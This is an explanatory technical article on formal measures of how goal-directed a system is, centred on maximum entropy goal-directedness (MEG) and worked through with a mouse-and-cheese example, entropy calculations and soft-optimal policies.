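# Measures of How Goal-Directed a System Is

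## What is being measured, and the ideas the measures use

Measures of goal-directedness formally quantify how strongly a system's behaviour supports the claim that it pursues a goal. The system can be an animal, a person, a thermostat or a trained neural network. Some measures come from research on artificial intelligence, where people worry about machines that competently pursue the wrong thing, and others come from the study of living systems. They address an old philosophical question about when it makes sense to explain what a thing does by what it wants.

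*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler, yes-or-no test: a system is an agent if it would change how it acts when its actions came to influence the world differently. A firm that sets prices for profit passes, because it would set other prices if its customers cared more or less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. A thermostat on its own also fails, because it would carry on as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. But the larger system that includes its engineers passes, because they would have designed the thermostat differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues grant that the distinction is less clear in practice, since people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in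 others.

A bare yes also throws information away. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) followed a language model agent through grids with obstacles and a goal square. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids became larger and more cluttered. It also fell in a roughly straight line with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. One label for that agent would hide most of what is interesting about it. (The share of optimal moves has a weakness of its own, since it presupposes the goal. A low figure could come from a clumsy agent with the intended goal or from a skilled agent with some other one.)

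"Degree" can mean a degree of confidence or a degree of the trait itself. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compute a degree of confidence by starting at even odds that a system is an agent or a device, then updating those odds on its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead compute a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is higher the better a supposed goal predicts what the system does. They still advise reading the score as evidence of a goal, and a system may have a goal that the chosen variables give no evidence of.

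### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side it is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. S is the cheese's side, D is the mouse's move, and T is the outcome.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the mouse can observe. One policy is to always go towards the cheese. Another is to go towards it with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side it is on. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that fit the supposed goal better, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome under the policy. A mouse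 that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always goes towards it has an expected utility of 1, and one that flips a coin has 0.

To say what causes what, the example needs a *causal Bayesian network*. This is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, with a probability for each variable given the variables that point into it. If D records left or right, arrows run from S to D, because the mouse looks before it moves, and from both S and D to T. Multiplying the pieces gives the probability of any complete course of events:

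P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

For the 80% mouse, "cheese on the left, mouse goes left, mouse eats" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The network is causal because it also correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Forcing a variable to some value removes its factor from the product and leaves the others unchanged. If an experimenter pushes the mouse left regardless of where the cheese is, P(D | S) drops out and the probability that the mouse eats is 0.5. If the experimenter just sees the mouse go left on its own, the cheese is probably there, and the probability is 0.8.

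A *causal influence diagram* (CID) turns the network into a decision problem. The modeller marks D as a decision and S and T as chance variables, adds a utility variable U that depends on T, and removes P(D | S), because the policy is now open to choice. Specifying a policy makes all the probabilities defined again. MacDermott and colleagues treat U as a hypothesis about the mouse rather than something found inside it. The modeller adds U to see whether it helps predict what the mouse does.

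Problems with several moves are modelled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each step has a state, a decision and a utility, and the next state depends only on the present state and decision. The mouse's single move also fits this definition. The first state is which side the cheese is on, and the second is whether the mouse has eaten. If the mouse could smell the direction of the cheese but didn't know its own position, the problem would be a *partially observable* MDP, which CIDs can also represent.

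### Entropy, information and description length

*Entropy* is the average surprise in a random variable, −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit. To an observer who knows where the cheese is, the 80% mouse's move has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and the move of the mouse that never misses has zero entropy.

*Cross-entropy* is the average surprise of an observer who expects probabilities q when the true ones are p, and it equals −Σ p log q. An observer with no idea what mice do gives each direction probability one half, and averages 0.69 nats of surprise per move whatever the mouse does. Against the 80% mouse, an observer who expects it to head for the cheese with probability 0.8 averages 0.50 nats, the lowest possible. An overconfident observer who gives that move probability 0.99 averages 0.93 nats, which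 is worse than having no idea. MacDermott and colleagues write these quantities with the sign reversed, as −0.50 and −0.69, and MEG comes from the difference between two such figures.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Before looking at the cheese, an observer has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the 80% mouse's move, and afterwards 0.50, so the cheese's side and the move share 0.19 nats. Five mice show how these quantities come apart:

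| Policy | Expected utility | Entropy of the move, given the cheese's side (nats) | Mutual information between side and move (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Towards it with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | −1 | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left is exactly as predictable as one that always goes to the cheese, so predictability alone can't show that a system has a goal. The mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move does distinguish these two mice. But it is the same for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always flees from it, because it measures how much the move depends on the cheese's position, not whether the move is toward the cheese or away from it.

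The *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer (a machine that can run any program). Describing a system by its goal can be shorter than describing its mechanism. In an experiment by Orseau and colleagues, a system moves around a grid with four coloured balloons in it. Described as a device, it reacts to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and to its own last move (four). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic rules, and picking one from a plain list takes 48 bits. Picking one of the four balloons as its goal takes 2 bits. The comparison is rough, because a regular rule, such as following the wall, has a program much shorter than its place in the list, and the goal is only useful together with a program that plans routes. Orseau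 and colleagues also give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves. Its description as a mechanism is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. For a thermostat, "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The mouse example is too small for this sort of comparison. It has two situations and two moves, so 2 bits specify any deterministic policy, and a goal can hardly be described in fewer. Kenton and colleagues raise this as a general objection to definitions based on compression, because no behaviour can be compressed much when only a few are possible.

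### Every policy is optimal for something

It would be natural to call a system goal-directed if its policy is optimal for some utility function. Unfortunately every policy is, and the proof takes one line. Given a deterministic policy, define a reward for each state s and action a:

r(s, a) = 1 if a is what the policy does in s, and 0 otherwise

The policy gets a reward of 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can get, and any departure from it loses a point. By this standard, the mouse that always goes left perfectly maximises going left. A policy that randomises has no single action to reward, but rewarding everything equally makes it optimal too. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows that in decision processes that give reward only at the end, all policies are optimal if all final states have the same value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the general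 result that in any MDP, every policy is optimal for some reward function, and a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one.

Anything can be modelled as maximising some utility function, so if the choice of function is unrestricted, being optimal for one is no evidence that a system has a goal, though it may still have one. This is the *triviality problem*. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it to argue that a system can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the logic but argues that if modelling a system as a maximiser is useful, that does suggest the system has a goal.

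The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already made usefulness the test. *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later *True Believers* (1981) describe a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. The predictor treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, a system that this method predicts reliably, over a wide range of behaviour, has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, and there is no further fact to look for. The predictions needn't be exact. In a typical chess position the rules allow many moves, but perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most moves even when it can't identify the one they will play. The resulting prediction is a set of probabilities, which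 cross-entropy can score.

Dennett anticipated the triviality problem with the example of the lectern in his lecture hall. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. He answers that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. One may object that this makes goals relative to the observer's ignorance, since Martians with perfect physics could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement without mentioning what the broker wants. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. Countless different movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market, and what those movements have in common is visible only from the intentional stance. He holds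 that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective matter.

The formal measures need a calculation where Dennett could rely on what everyone already knew about the lectern. Each rules out the tailored goal in its own way, and each requires the person measuring to make some choice. Measures that grew out of the study of living systems replace utility with survival. Semantic information, for instance, is the part of a system's information about its surroundings that affects whether it goes on existing. Other measures fix a goal and count the alternatives. Only one of the mouse's four deterministic policies always gets the cheese, whereas three do at least as well at getting the cheese as always going left. Goal-directed intelligence, a measure by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, penalizes complex goals, so a reward that merely copies the policy, and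 is about as complex as the policy, does not raise the score. MEG restricts the target variables, which are the features of the world over which a candidate utility function is defined. If these include the cheese but not the mouse's own moves, no candidate can reward going left, and none predicts the always-left mouse any better than a coin flip.

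## Maximum entropy goal-directedness toward a known goal

Suppose the modeller hypothesizes that the mouse's goal is to get the cheese, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. To score this goal by how well it predicts the mouse's behaviour, the modeller needs a way to turn the utility function into predicted moves. The utility function ranks the moves but doesn't specify how often a mouse that wants cheese will choose a worse one.

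The simplest rule would be to predict the best move every time. But this gives every mistake a probability of zero, and the surprise of an event with probability zero is infinite. The 80% mouse errs one time in five, so by this rule the cheese hypothesis would predict it infinitely worse than a coin flip does. Only perfect agents could ever count as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making a separate prediction for every level of competence:

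1. Fix an expected utility u that some policy can attain. For the mouse, this is any number from −1 to 1.
2. Among all the policies that attain u, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose moves are hardest to predict.
3. Repeat this for every attainable u, and collect the results in one set, the *maximum entropy policy set*.
4. Find the member of the set that best predicts the observed policy, meaning the one that gives the highest average log-probability to the moves the system actually makes.
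5. Subtract the average log-probability that a uniform guess gives to those moves.

In symbols, for an observed policy π and a utility function U:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in the set of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, |D| is the number of actions available at decision D, and E_π is the average over the courses of events that π produces.

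### Why the most random policy

Step 2 applies the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Jaynes argued that someone who knows only a few facts about a probability distribution should choose the one with the highest entropy among those that fit the facts, because any other choice would assume information they don't have.

In the mouse example, the only thing we are given is the mouse's expected utility. Let p_L be the probability that it goes towards the cheese when the cheese is on the left, and p_R the same for the right. The expected utility is p_L + p_R − 1, so an expected utility of 0.6 only requires the two probabilities to add up to 1.6. They could be 0.8 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.6, or 0.6 and 1. The even split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and the two uneven splits each have 0.34. The hypothesis "it wants cheese and usually gets it" gives no reason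 to expect the mouse to do better on one side than the other, so the even split is the natural prediction.

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* gives another argument for maximum entropy. It treats prediction as a game against an opponent who may pick any distribution that fits the known facts. The maximum entropy distribution is the prediction with the smallest worst-case surprise. In the mouse example, an observer who predicts a 0.8 chance of success on both sides averages 0.50 nats of surprise against every mouse with an expected utility of 0.6, whether or not the mouse favours one side. Another observer expects the mouse to favour the left, and predicts 0.99 on the left and 0.61 on the right. This observer averages only 0.34 nats if the mouse always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right, but 1.17 nats if the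 sides are reversed.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends this guarantee to sequences of decisions in which the agent learns new information between actions. It uses *causal entropy*, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The entropy of the whole sequence of events is unsuitable because it also includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it creates a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, suppose a mouse can choose between two doors, one leading to a fixed room and the other to one of eight rooms at random. The policy that maximises total entropy takes the second door eight times out of nine, which looks like a preference for risk,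 while the policy that maximises causal entropy takes each door half the time.

### The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time

With a single decision, one can find the maximum entropy policies by hand. To maximise entropy at a fixed expected utility, add β times the expected utility to the entropy and maximise the sum, where β is a Lagrange multiplier (a number that one adjusts until the constraint holds). Setting the derivative with respect to each action's probability to zero gives

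log π(d | s) = β·E[U | d, s] + a constant that is the same for every action d

and, once the probabilities add up to 1,

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

This is a *soft-optimal policy*, which weights actions exponentially by their value and is otherwise as random as possible. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. The policy is uniformly random when β is zero, takes only the best actions when β is infinite, and favours worse actions when β is negative.

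For the mouse, the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), whichever side the cheese is on. The table below shows how well some of these policies predict the 80% mouse. "Accuracy" is negative cross-entropy.

| β | Predicted probability of going towards the cheese | Expected utility of the predicted policy | Accuracy on the 80% mouse (nats) | Gain over a uniform guess (nats) |
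|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 2.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best prediction has β = ln 2, or about 0.69, because e^β is then 2 and the predicted probability of success is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Its accuracy is −0.50, against −0.69 for the uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19 nats. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy with the subscript 0.8, which is its success probability, but by their definition the subscript should be its expected utility, 0.6.) For a mouse that never misses, accuracy rises toward 0 as β goes to infinity, so MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

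MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. With a gain of 0.19 nats, each observed move multiplies the odds that the mouse wants cheese and gets it 80% of the time, rather than moving at random, by a geometric average of about 1.21. Ten trials multiply the odds by about 7. For the perfect mouse, each move doubles the odds, so ten trials multiply them by 1,024.

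An observer who has only a record of the mouse's behaviour can replace the expectation in the formula with an average over the record. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for any one prediction fixed in advance but not when the observer uses the same record to choose the best prediction. After a single trial, every mouse scores 0.69, even one that flips a coin, because some policy in the set predicts with certainty whatever the mouse did. The error shrinks with more data. After 100 trials, the coin-flipping mouse scores about 0.005 on average.

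### Units, bounds and ties

Utility has no natural unit or zero point, so the score shouldn't depend on a modeller's choice of either. It doesn't, and this follows from the definition. Let the new utility function be a·U + b, with a not equal to zero. A policy has expected utility u under the old function exactly when it has a·u + b under the new one, so the same policies tie. The most random policy in each tied group is therefore unchanged, as are the maximum entropy policy set and the score. For example, if cheese is worth 10 and no cheese is worth 0, the 80% mouse has an expected utility of 8 and the best β falls to 0.14, but the predicted probability is still 0.8 and MEG is still 0.19.

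The lowest possible score is zero. The set always includes the uniform policy, because it is the most random policy and therefore the most random way to attain its own expected utility. Using it as a prediction gains nothing over a uniform guess, so the best prediction in the set can't do worse than zero. A system that acts uniformly at random scores zero, because no prediction beats the uniform one.

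This proof replaced an earlier one. In an online exchange about the paper, a reviewer pointed out that the original argument for the lower bound failed because a prediction's accuracy can fall arbitrarily far below that of a uniform guess. MacDermott agreed that the proof was wrong but thought the proposition was still true, and corrected the argument. The fact that the set contains the uniform policy is enough to repair the proof.

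No log-probability can exceed zero, so the gain at each decision is at most log |D|, and a system's maximum score is the sum of these logarithms over all its decisions. One choice between two moves allows 0.69 nats, and ten choices among four moves allow 13.9. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, since more decisions give an observer more chances to detect a goal, but it makes comparing systems awkward. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 1.9 over ten separate pieces of cheese, while a perfect mouse that faces one piece scores only 0.69, even though the first mouse pursues cheese less reliably.

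A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only optimal policy. Every CID has a deterministic optimal policy, so a unique optimal policy must be deterministic. It must also be in the set, because no other policy attains the maximum utility. It therefore predicts itself with certainty.

This argument fails when several moves are tied for best. If the mouse has four moves, two of which lead to the cheese, and it always takes the same one of the two, it never misses. But the most random policy that never misses takes each of those two moves half the time, so it gives the mouse's actual move a probability of ½. The score is log ½ − log ¼ = 0.69, half of the maximum of 1.39. A mouse that never misses scores 0.29 if three of the four moves lead to the cheese, and 0 if all four do. In general, when k of n moves are best, always taking the same one of them scores log(n/k).

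The reviewer had complained that the claim about maximum scores depends heavily on the optimal policy being unique, which it often isn't. MacDermott replied that the score should work this way. Following the only optimal policy for some goal is strong evidence of that goal, while following one of many is weaker evidence, since it could more easily happen by accident. At the extreme, every policy is optimal for a constant utility function, and it would be absurd to give them all the top score. This seems right, and it is also how known-utility MEG handles the triviality problem, since a policy gets little credit for being optimal when many others are too.

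### Systems that avoid the goal

The factor a in the rescaling proof may be negative. Multiplying the mouse's utilities by −1 swaps the values of cheese and no cheese, and the score stays the same. So a mouse that always flees the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it, and a mouse that gets it 20% of the time scores 0.19. The best predictions for the mouse that always flees and the mouse that gets the cheese 20% of the time use a negative β.

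MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely a system's performance on a utility function is to be accidental. Missing the cheese every time is as hard to do by accident as finding it every time. The online reviewer also liked this property, and wanted any measure of goal-directedness toward human values to give a high score to both a superintelligence that serves those values and one that works against them because of a sign error.

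MacDermott and colleagues describe, but don't adopt, a signed variant that tells the two apart. It multiplies the score by +1 if the policy's expected utility is above that of the uniform policy and by −1 if it is below, so the fleeing mouse gets −0.69. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) later used a signed measure for language models. It compares an agent's performance with the best it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and negative values mean worse than random. Unlike MEG, this measure can give its top score to a clumsy agent that does its best.

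### Goals out of reach

A system scores zero on any goal that it can't affect. Suppose the utility is +1 if the cheese starts on the left and −1 if it starts on the right. The causal diagram has no arrow from the mouse's move to the cheese's starting place, so every policy has the same expected utility, zero. The uniform policy is the most random of these, so it is the only one in the set of maximum entropy policies, and the set can't be used to predict the mouse's moves better than a uniform guess would.

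Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this settles the matter. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They accept that MEG is zero here, but argue that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours come out equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

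A mouse in a grid with no cheese gets the lowest score, the same as a mouse that ignores cheese right in front of it. The formula therefore doesn't count every wandering mouse as seeking cheese, but it can't distinguish a hungry mouse from an indifferent one in the empty grid. Any measure that uses only behaviour in that grid would have the same limitation, because the behaviour there carries no information about cheese.

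In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that the score is less clearly zero here, because it depends on what "affecting" the utility means, and one can model the mouse's choices as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues do state their proposition in terms of arrows in the diagram, and a modeller might draw one from the move to the outcome. But their proof only requires that every policy have the same expected utility. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy does, with or without the arrow, so the score is zero. A modeller who also assigns utility to, say, arriving later has changed the goal and can get a different score.

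### Only the expected utility counts

In problems with several steps, the best move depends on later moves, so the calculation is longer, but it leads to a simple result. For any MDP, MacDermott and colleagues prove that there is exactly one maximum entropy policy at each attainable level and that it is soft-optimal. The formula is the one given above, with a *soft value* Q_β(s, a) in place of the immediate utility. This value is the utility at the present step plus the expected value V_β of the next state, on the assumption that later moves are soft-optimal too. (Soft value iteration computes these numbers backwards from the last step.) The log-probability of a move is then

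log π_β(a | s) = β·Q_β(s, a) − β·V_β(s), where V_β(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β·Q_β(s, a))

Replace Q_β with its two parts. Each move contributes β times the utility at that step, plus β times the expected value of the next state, minus β times the value of the present state. Now add up the contributions over a whole course of events and average over what the observed policy does. The value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign, as the next state, and once with a minus sign, as the present one. These cancel, and what remains is

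average log-probability of the system's moves = β·u − F(β)

where u is the expected utility of the observed policy and F(β) is β times the soft value of the first state, averaged over the possible first states. Gleave and Toyer go through the same cancellation in their account of inverse reinforcement learning, and note that it requires the observed agent to act in the same environment as the model. F depends on the environment, the utility function and β. The observed policy appears only in u. Therefore

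MEG_U(π) = max over β of [ β·u − F(β) ] + Σ_D log |D|

and two policies with the same expected utility always get the same score.

The formula also determines how MEG varies with u, the observed policy's expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the accuracy in β is u minus the expected utility of the soft-optimal policy with that β. This slope is zero when the two are equal, so the best prediction always has the same expected utility as the observed policy. The best-fitting β is positive if the system does better than random and negative if it does worse. If u rises slightly, the term β·u rises by β times the increase, and readjusting β has no first-order effect, so the slope of MEG in u is the best-fitting β. MEG is zero at the random policy's expected utility and rises as u moves away from it in either direction.

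MacDermott stated this property from memory in the online exchange and thought it would follow from the soft-optimal form of the policies, but hadn't worked through a proof. The argument above proves it for MDPs. It also shows that the curve gets steeper as u increases, because β grows with u. For the one-move mouse, going from 50% to 60% success adds 0.02 nats, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.33.

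The best prediction has the same expected utility as the observed policy, so the formula gives it the same accuracy on that policy as on itself, which is minus its own entropy. MEG therefore equals the entropy of the uniform policy minus the entropy of the most random policy that does as well as the observed one. For the 80% mouse, this is 0.69 − 0.50. The score is how much less random than the uniform policy a policy must be, at minimum, to do as well as the system does.

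The lopsided mouse always succeeds when the cheese is on the left and succeeds 60% of the time when it is on the right. Its average success rate is 80% and its expected utility is 0.6, so its MEG is 0.19 nats, the same as for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. But the lopsided mouse is much easier to predict, and an observer who knew its habit could reach an accuracy of −0.34. MEG compares only −0.50, the accuracy of predicting from the goal and the average success rate, with −0.69, the accuracy of guessing at random. The other 0.16 nats come from knowing that the mouse does better on the left, which the goal of getting cheese doesn't explain.

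The lopsided mouse also shows that MEG differs from mutual information. Both are 0.19 nats for the 80% mouse, but only because it treats the two sides alike. For the lopsided mouse, the mutual information between its move and the cheese's side is 0.27 nats.

When the goal is known and the problem is an MDP, MEG is average performance on a different scale. This scale is useful because it doesn't depend on the units of utility, and success that comes easily adds little to the score. But MEG doesn't measure how the system achieves its performance, so it can't distinguish an agent that performs consistently from one that does very well in some situations and very badly in others.

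### The method that MEG adapts

The method comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. A common approach describes behaviour by features, such as the time a driver spends on each kind of road, and looks for a policy with the same average features as the demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues observe that this leaves the policy badly underdetermined, because usually no optimal policy matches a flawed demonstrator but many random policies do. They choose the matching policy with the highest causal entropy. This policy is soft-optimal for a weighted sum of the features, and they interpret the weights as the demonstrator's reward function.

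They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five flights of 100 steps each in which an optimal hovering controller acted with added noise. A rival method designed to make the demonstrated flights optimal produced poor controllers, because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the noisy ones. Measured by the original cost function, the maximum causal entropy controller always performed at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

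Ziebart and colleagues look for the reward function that fits a system's behavior. MEG takes a utility function as given and measures how well it fits. It therefore needs only one constraint, on expected utility, while their method needs one for each feature. The utility function also doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features.

It may seem simpler to skip the maximum entropy policy set and put the known utility function straight into Ziebart's formula, which amounts to fixing β at 1. Researchers often do this with nonlinear reward functions, and Gleave and Toyer report that it seems to work well in practice, although the original justification no longer applies. For measuring goal-directedness it fails, because in Ziebart's formula the size of the utilities determines how random the predicted policy is. With utilities of +1 and −1 the formula predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese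 with probability 0.88. With +2 and −2, which express the same preference, it predicts 0.98. The accuracy of these predictions is as follows, with −0.69 for a uniform guess:

| Mouse | Accuracy with +1 and −1 (nats) | Accuracy with +2 and −2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | −0.13 | −0.018 |
| Towards it with probability 0.8 | −0.53 | −0.82 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the figures −0.13 and −0.018 to show that doubling the utilities would make the mouse look more goal-directed. These figures are for the perfect mouse, though they appear beside the 80% mouse's score of 0.19. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities instead makes the cheese hypothesis look worse than chance. MEG allows β to adjust, so when the utilities double, the best β for the 80% mouse halves from 0.69 to 0.35, and the predicted probability stays at 0.8 and the score at 0.19.

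## Unknown goals and the choice of utility functions

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without knowing in what way. For such cases they define the score for a *utility class*, the set of utility functions that the measure may try, and keep the best result:

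MEG_class(π) = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π)

Each candidate utility function has its own set of maximum entropy policies, one for each level of expected utility, so the search covers goals and levels of competence together.

The modeller can name some *target variables* instead of listing functions. The class then contains every function that assigns a number to each combination of their values. For the mouse, the target could be T, whether it gets the cheese. A utility function over T consists of two numbers, one for cheese and one for no cheese. Shifting and rescaling don't change the score, so only which number is larger matters. That leaves three distinct functions, which represent wanting the cheese, avoiding it and being indifferent. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 nats on the first two and 0 on indifference, so its score toward T is 0.19.

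Even three outcomes allow infinitely many utility functions. If the mouse can end up with brie, cheddar or nothing, one can set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, but the third can have any value in between. For large classes of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues search with a neural network. The search may miss the best candidate, so it gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

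Enlarging the class of utility functions can never lower the score, because the score is the maximum over that class. Adding a target variable can't lower it either, since the functions of the cheese and the weather include all those that depend only on the cheese. It therefore makes little sense to compare two systems' scores unless both are computed over the same class.

### The mouse that always goes left

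The table gives the scores of four mice toward different targets, in nats. S is the side where the cheese starts. As before, the lopsided mouse always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right.

| Targets | Always left | Always towards the cheese | Towards it with probability 0.8 | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
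| The mouse's own position after the move | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| S, the cheese's side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S and T together | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, and so does a mouse that flips a coin. No function of T distinguishes them, so the always-left mouse scores 0 toward the cheese. Toward its own position it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, because going left is the only optimal policy for a mouse that wants to be on the left. That score may be right, since a mouse with a nest on the left would behave in exactly this way.

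The bottom row is more worrying. The always-left mouse scores 0 toward S, which it can't affect, and 0 toward T, but 0.69 toward the two together, because S and T jointly reveal the move. The mouse must have gone left if the cheese was on the left and the mouse got it, or if the cheese was on the right and the mouse missed it. A utility function that gives +1 to these two combinations and −1 to the other two therefore rewards going left, even though the move isn't one of its inputs. The modeller has to leave the moves off the list of targets and also check that nobody could work them out from the targets on it.

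MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, given an expressive enough class of utility functions. The class must include functions that depend on the situation as well as the action. For example, the mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 if utility depends only on its position, because it ends up on the left half the time, as it would if it chose at random. If utility can also depend on the situation, a function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes makes that policy uniquely optimal, and it gets the top score.

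Policies that randomise fare no differently. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly soft-optimal for some reward over states and actions. One such reward is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

At the last step, the exponentials of these rewards are the policy's own probabilities, which add up to 1, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. The same calculation then applies to the next-to-last step, and so on back to the start. With β = 1, the soft-optimal policy is therefore π itself. No policy predicts π better than π does, so the score is the entropy of the uniform policy minus the entropy of π, and with such targets MEG measures only how predictable a system is. The lopsided mouse gets its 0.36 in the bottom row this way, although strictly that score is a limit, because a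 success rate of 100% requires an infinitely strong preference.

A language model's actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it writes. It chooses each one after reading the text so far, so the text contains both its actions and the situations in which it chose them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that always picks the most likely next token scores log 50,000 = 10.8 nats per token for goal-directedness toward its own text, whether it writes an argument or repeats one word. MacDermott and colleagues say that such a score would not be very insightful. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* instead uses outcomes of a stated task, such as the height of a tower that the model builds from blocks.

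A high score also doesn't identify the goal. Cao and colleagues note that with n states and k actions, a reward that depends on both consists of nk numbers, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, so one policy in one environment generally can't determine the reward up to a constant. They prove that two policies for the same reward can, if the discount factors differ or the environments are different enough.

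### Instructions, missing targets and coarse variables

Sometimes the modeller has to include an input among the targets. Suppose a robot fetches a cup or a book, whichever its owner asks for, and the owner asks for each half the time. The robot scores 0 toward the fetched object alone, because it brings each object half the time, as a random robot would. Its goal is to bring what the owner asked for, which only a function of both the request and the object can express. It scores 0.69 toward the two together. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that the goal-directedness of agents that take instructions can be fully appreciated only when the instruction is among the targets.

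But the request and the object reveal the robot's choice, just as S and T reveal the mouse's move, so a robot that ignores its owner and always brings the book also scores 0.69. To test for obedience, the modeller should narrow the class to one function that gives +1 if the object matches the request and −1 if it doesn't. The obedient robot then still scores 0.69, while the one that always brings the book scores 0. A robot that always brings the wrong object also scores 0.69, unless the modeller uses the signed variant of the score. The problem is less severe in a bigger task. If two of four routes lead to each object, the request and the object no longer reveal the route, and a robot with a fixed route for each request scores 0.69 out of a possible 1.39.

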